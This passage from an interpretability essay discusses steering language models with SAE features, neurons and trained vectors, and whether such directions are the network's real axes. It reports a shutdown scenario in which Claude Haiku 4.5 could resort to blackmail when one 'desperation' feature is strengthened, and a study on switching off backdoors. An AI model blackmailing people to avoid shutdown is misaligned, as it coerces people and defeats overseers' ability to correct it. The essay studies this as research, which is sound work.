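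In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Later layers therefore seem to respond to a direction in much the same way wherever it enters the residual stream. That helps explain why steering with neurons works, but the same direction would presumably have the same effect if it came from an SAE.

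These rankings are useful to someone who wants to control a model, but they don't show which candidates are likely to be the network's units. Prompts steer best, even though a prompt is not a unit of the network. A vector trained to steer may also steer better than the direction the network normally uses, because training selects for whatever changes the output.

### Features that look alike

The effect of a feature can also depend on the question. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both seemed to represent green. Both features responded to similar text, promoted similar words and were active when the model had to name the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for the colour codes used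 in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

If the researchers had tested only the question about grass, they might have concluded that the second feature had no causal role. Instead, they used the connections to make a prediction about a new prompt, and the experiment confirmed it. A confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than finding an intervention strength at which a feature has some effect.

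Goel and colleagues tested the approach on ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages .5, it scored .457 from examples of activating text alone. Adding the connections improved the score to .381, and also adding the words each feature promoted improved it to .355. With four candidates, .355 puts the right feature at an average rank of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Examples of activating text, the usual way to describe features, were therefore almost no help in predicting which feature would steer, and the connections helped only modestly.

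The same problem arose in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that learns it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognised the test and refused to take part. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. That feature was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. An auditor who monitored one of the others could miss the danger. Goel and colleagues do not report whether strengthening the feature that led to blackmail also affected other traits, such as honesty or caution, so the experiment does not show that the feature affects desperation alone.

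### Why rival directions can all steer

Steering with SAE features, differences in means, trained vectors or neurons can change a model's output in the intended direction. If these methods give nearly parallel vectors for a concept, their results don't really conflict. But when the vectors differ, steering shows only that each one affects the output, not which of them the network uses. The same applies to circuits, which Arora and colleagues could trace through neurons as well as through SAE features.

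Interventions succeed so often because a push can work without pointing in the most effective direction. For a small push δ, the change in the log-odds of an output is approximately g · δ, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest. A push at 60 degrees to g has half the effect of an equally long push along g. A researcher can make up the difference by doubling the push, though at some point the longer push will damage the text.

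Steering is still more than luck, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to g. But a direction that detects something can fail to control it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, in 16 language models. They built one direction from questions that Anthropic had used to catch such models, and it worked no better than random directions. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so researchers can overlook side effects even when they test for them.

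With larger pushes, a direction can stop corresponding to a concept at all. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly one applies it. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. If steering towards a task showed that a direction represents it, the first vector would represent four tasks at once.

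One could object that Hewitt searched for these vectors, whereas SAE training does not specify what effects its directions should have. Hewitt replies that SAE directions and differences in means are no more natural, and asks critics to define the term. This reply is partly convincing, but finding such vectors does not show that typical SAE features behave so strangely. The features that Mueller and colleagues tested had nearly additive effects even at high strengths, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

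### Comparing a direction with its rotations

A better test would compare a pair of features with rotated versions of the same pair. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions d₁ for French and d₂ for legal language. Later layers start to produce French only when the activation along d₁ exceeds 1, and legal language only when the activation along d₂ exceeds 1. The two outputs are then max(0, a − 1) and max(0, b − 1), where *a* and *b* are the activations along the two directions. A researcher with the wrong axes might instead have found

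u = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and v = (d₁ − d₂)/√2.

The table shows how much French the network produces after pushes of length 2, starting from zero.

| Pair of directions | First push alone | Second push alone | Predicted sum | Both pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₂ | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| u and v | .41 | .41 | .83 | 1.83 |

Both u and v steer the network towards French. The direction v does so selectively, because it also moves the activation along d₂ further below its threshold, so the network produces no legal language. Selective effects are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a convincing case that a direction is the right axis. Only applying u and v together reveals that they are the wrong axes, because their separate effects predict less than half of the combined effect.

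In a real network, researchers could take a few features that are often active together, rotate them at random within the subspace they span, and repeat the experiment with pushes of the same length. Random directions from the whole activation space are a weaker comparison, because later layers may hardly respond to them. The pushes should stay within the range that natural text produces, and the predictions should cover combinations that nobody used to choose the features or tune their strengths.

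If the original features predicted new combinations better than nearly all their rotations, and had fewer side effects, that would be good evidence that the network's later layers use those axes. This comparison would make Mueller and colleagues' finding of additive effects much more informative. If the rotated features did just as well, the later layers would probably be responding linearly over that range. One set of axes could still be more selective, but only relative to the concepts the researcher chose to measure. For example, a researcher who measured "French or legal" and "French rather than legal" would find u and v more selective.
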